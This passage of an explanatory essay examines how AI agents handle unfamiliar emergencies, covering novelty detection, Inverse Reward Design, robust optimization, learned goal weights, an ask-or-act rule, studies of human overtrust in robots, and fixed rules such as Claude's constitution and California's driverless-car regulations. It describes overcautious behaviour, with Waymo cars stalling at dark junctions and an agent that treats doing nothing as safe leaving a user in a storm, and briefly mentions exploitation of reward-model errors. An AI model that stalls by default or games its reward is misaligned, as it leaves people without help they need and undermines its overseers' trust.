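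None of these tests involves an emergency, and newer models would probably score higher. The tests are still relevant because an agent needs some estimate of how often it is right. If it is wrong about a quarter of the time on questions about hobbies and lifestyle, a developer would need separate evidence before trusting it to book the last seat out of a city in an emergency.

### Noticing that a case is unfamiliar

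The simplest remedy is to detect when a case is unlike the training data and switch to something safer. A detector might measure how far the case is from past ones, how probable it is under a model of the training data, or how much separately trained models disagree about it.

Each signal can fail. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained models on small photographs of things such as animals and vehicles. The models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which weren't in the training data, than to photographs like those they were trained on. Disagreement can fail as a signal because models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that combining several reward models reduced the exploitation of their errors but didn't eliminate it, since all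 of them made similar errors. Ten models trained on data in which danger is always zero could likewise all give danger no weight.

Because emergencies are rare, even an accurate detector can also raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's decisions occurs in an emergency, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, it will raise about 100 false alarms and one real one. A user who has to deal with every alarm will soon learn to dismiss them.

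San Francisco's power cut would also have been easy to miss from any single car, because each dark signal was a familiar case with a known procedure and only the number of them was new. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Personal agents may need something similar. One user trying to change her flight is routine, but 5,000 trying within ten minutes suggests that something has happened.

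### Choosing an action that every plausible utility function accepts

A detector can flag a case as new, but the agent still has to choose an action. Many utility functions fit routine data, so the agent could keep all of them and look for an action that does tolerably well under each.

The best-known early version is *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues. They imagine a designer who writes a reward function for a robot that must cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She never thinks about lava, because her test sites have none. Most robots would take the function literally and drive through lava at no cost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the function as evidence about what the designer wants. The robot asks how well the behaviour it produces at the test sites would serve each possible true reward, and gives more credence to rewards that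 it would serve well:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned at the test sites)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Because the test sites had no lava, reward functions that heavily penalize lava remain as plausible as those that ignore it. A robot that plans cautiously across all these reward functions drives around the lava.

Avoiding anything new is attractive when a detour takes little time or effort. But the method does not distinguish lava from a harmless new surface, and would avoid both. In a station fire, a service door that a commuter has never used is also new, so an assistant that avoided everything absent from her record might steer her away from the only safe exit.

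The result also depends on how the agent compares the utility functions. Suppose a storm is coming, the user is unreachable, and her agent can buy the last seat out of the city. Three utility functions fit her past behaviour. The table gives an invented probability for each function and shows how far each option falls short of what she would have wanted if that function were correct.

| | Buy the seat | Do nothing |
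|---|---|---|
| She wants to leave (60%) | 0 | −1,000 |
| She would rather stay (39%) | −10 | 0 |
| She would want a stranded family to have it (1%) | −1,500 | 0 |
| Average | −19 | −600 |
| Average of the worst 10% | −159 | −1,000 |
| Worst case | −1,500 | −1,000 |

If an agent considers only the worst case, a possibility with a 1% chance will stop it from acting. Newer methods allow a compromise. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) describes a method that lets the designer choose a balance between the average outcome and the average of the worst few per cent. In the example, both measures favour buying the seat, so any balance between them does too.

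The averages need probabilities, though, and the user's routine record can't supply them if all three functions fit it equally well. The probabilities then have to come from other people's choices or from an assumption. Using the worst case requires no probabilities, but the result depends heavily on which functions the designer includes, because it is nearly always possible to invent one that makes a given action terrible.

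The choice of zero point also matters. Suppose the designer drops the third function and measures everything relative to doing nothing. Buying the seat scores +1,000 if the user wants to leave and −10 if she doesn't, while doing nothing scores zero either way. Doing nothing then has the best worst case, whereas buying the seat does when outcomes are measured against what she would have wanted, as in the table. A cautious design that treats inaction as neutral would therefore leave her in the storm to save her the price of a ticket, much as Waymo's cars stood still at junctions because stopping is normally safe.

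### Letting the weights vary

If people's priorities change in an emergency, a system could change the weights on its goals to match the situation. A designer could write these changes by hand, for instance by multiplying the weight on safety by ten when an alarm sounds. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead let a system learn the changes.

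Their design has two parts. First, an agent learns to act under many different weightings of three goals, which are achievement, energy and safety. A second network then looks at the agent's current state *s* and produces the weights, and the agent takes the action with the highest total:

w₁(s)Q₁ + w₂(s)Q₂ + w₃(s)Q₃

Each Q is the long-run payoff the agent expects for one goal. The second network learns only from a higher goal, such as surviving as long as possible. In Liu and colleagues' simple grid worlds, it learned to switch priorities with the situation. For example, the agent might put energy first while it can still recharge and achievement first once it can't. The learned weights outperformed the fixed and handwritten weights the researchers tried.

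Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the method. The second network can only choose among behaviours that the first part has learned, so if none of them suits a new situation, no choice of weights will fully make up for it.

For an agent that serves a person, the bigger problem is choosing the higher goal. In a simulation, the goal can be to survive as long as possible, but few people want only that, and someone who goes back to help a stranger clearly doesn't. The designer therefore still has to find out what the person values. The second network also needs training data from emergencies, which a user's routine record doesn't contain.

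A system could also learn the wrong change in preferences, since people may avoid crowded exits in an emergency only because they expect slow queues. If it learned to "double the weight on queues during an alarm", it would send the commuter on a long detour even if staff had opened extra doors and the queue was moving fast.

### When to ask

Asking the person avoids much of this guesswork. It costs time, however, and a simple rule shows when it is worthwhile. Let q be the agent's confidence that its choice is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and D the cost of the delay. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − q)L. If asking always gives the right answer, its only cost is D. The agent should therefore act without asking only when

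(1 − q)L < D

The table applies this rule with q = 0.98.

| | Expected loss from acting | D = 5 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 10 | 0.2 | Act | Act |
| L = 1,000 | 20 | Ask | Act |

The first row could describe a purchase the user can return. The second could describe the seat out of the city, where a short delay matters little if 50 seats are left but a lot if only one is. High stakes alone are no reason to ask, because delay often does more harm when the stakes are high.

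The weak point in this calculation is q, the agent's confidence that it is right. When L = 1,000 and D = 5, q must be above 99.5% for the agent to act alone. To be 95% sure that the agent's error rate was below 0.5%, a developer would have to see it handle about 600 similar cases without a mistake, and no developer has 600 similar emergencies to test it on. An agent that is as confident in unfamiliar cases as in everyday ones may also make bad decisions at lower stakes. If L = 100 and D is still 5, an agent that believes it is right 98% of the time expects to lose 2 by acting, so it acts. If it is actually right 70% of the time, the expected loss is 30 and it should have asked.

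The cost of delay can also change quickly, as Waymo found. KQED reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. If all 70 are free and each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 requests a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits long. At 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait over four minutes. D is then many times larger, even though the junction itself is the same.

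Each request also delays the ones behind it. If another 2,000 requests arrive before the queue clears, one extra question adds about 14 minutes to their combined wait, so a car that counts only its own delay will ask too often. Waymo's fix addresses this by letting the company tell its cars, in a regional outage, not to contact remote staff about dark signals at all, as its product director explained at the March hearing (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the rule's terms, Waymo has raised its estimate of D and decided that q is high enough.

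What the agent does while it waits also affects D. A car that waits in the junction for an answer may block a fire engine, but it delays hardly anyone if it pulls over before asking. A personal agent might be able to hold the seat for an hour while it tries to reach the user. Actions that keep her options open reduce the downside of asking and the loss from a wrong guess.

Sometimes nobody can answer the agent's questions. A developer can ask some in advance, as the triage researchers do, but only those the developer thinks of. When the user can answer, her reply may conflict with what she said earlier. This raises the question of whether her earlier or current wish should govern, which doctors also face with advance directives.

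### People who approve whatever the machine proposes

The rule assumes that the person's answer is right. A frightened person with little information may instead go along with whatever the machine suggests.

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency, even after seeing it perform badly, in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. A robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. Once they were in the room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. The robot then directed participants to a different exit from the one they had come in by. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it perform badly.

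Smaller follow-up tests included more obvious failures by the robot. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most participants still didn't leave the way they had come in.

The sample is small, but all 13 participants who had seen the robot fail still followed it, which would be unlikely if fewer than about four in five such people would do so. It is harder to tell why they followed it. Participants may have guessed that the fire was staged and played along, or assumed that a university wouldn't let its robot lead them into danger. Following the robot may also be reasonable for someone who doesn't know the building. People in the exit experiments tended to follow others towards exits they couldn't see, and participants may have treated the robot the same way.

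A screen-based study gave a different result. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had people find their way through a virtual maze with optional help from a robot. When the robot performed poorly, their reported trust fell by 53%, and people who trusted it less tended not to use it again. A developer relying on this study alone might have expected people in real smoke to abandon a bad robot. The two experiments differ in many ways, so the smoke may not explain the different results. Still, safety plans that rely on human correction need tests in conditions as close as possible to the emergency.

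In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants judged whether images showed enemies or civilians and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Asking for a person's opinion before showing the machine's is a common safeguard, but it did not protect these participants because they could still revise their answers. A system could keep the first answer and, if there is time, investigate the disagreement.

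Overtrust changes the ask-or-act rule. Suppose the user approves every correct proposal, but also approves a share *a* of the wrong ones. Asking is then worthwhile only if

(1 − q)(1 − a)L > D

With q = 0.98, L = 1,000 and D = 5, she has to catch more than a quarter of the agent's mistakes for asking to be worthwhile. If she catches only one in ten, asking reduces the expected loss by 2 units but adds a loss of 5. Under the formula, the agent should then act alone, but that doesn't make it any safer. A developer who had counted on her to catch every mistake would have badly underestimated the risk.

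The wording of a question can help the agent learn things that only the user knows. "Do you want to leave tonight, and is anyone coming with you?" is more useful for this than "Shall I book the 6 p.m. flight?", which invites a yes. The first question takes longer to answer, so it suits a storm that is a day away better than a fire.

### Rules fixed in advance

A developer can fall back on a rule for cases where an AI system has no time to ask what a person wants and no good estimate of it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies mostly on judgement but includes some firm rules. Under one of these, companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but regardless of their instructions, it should still point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

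A rule like this needs no model of the user's preferences, because nearly everyone would want a cooking assistant to mention the fire brigade if they wrote that their kitchen was on fire. Applying the rule when it isn't needed also does little harm, since the user only sees an unnecessary phone number. But it is a minimum standard for giving information. It doesn't settle whether an agent with access to someone's accounts should call an ambulance she has said she doesn't want, or spend her money on the last seat.

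The constitution also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. These limit what Claude itself may do and don't oblige it to prevent such harms by any means. Unlike duties to act, they can't conflict, because Claude can always satisfy all of them at once by refusing. An agent required to help everyone in danger may have time to help only one of two people. The constitution also acknowledges that refusing isn't automatically safe in other respects, which fits the evidence from San Francisco's junctions.

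California has since added rules for driverless cars. Companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Officials can also close an area electronically, and a company must then direct its fleet to leave within two minutes (Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). These rules address the failures on the night of the power cut more directly than refining the cars' preferences would. But a company can obey the second rule and still fail to clear the street, because a car stuck in a jam can't leave even when told to.

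Rules also cover only the situations their writers foresaw. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities and its cars kept meeting situations for which they had no set response. In November 2026, almost a year after the power cut, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Several of the cars couldn't get through and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service there again (Campbell (2026), *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). An instruction to cross dark junctions without asking doesn't help in a flood, but a broader rule, such as getting out of the traffic lane before waiting for help, might have reduced the harm both times if the cars still had somewhere to go.
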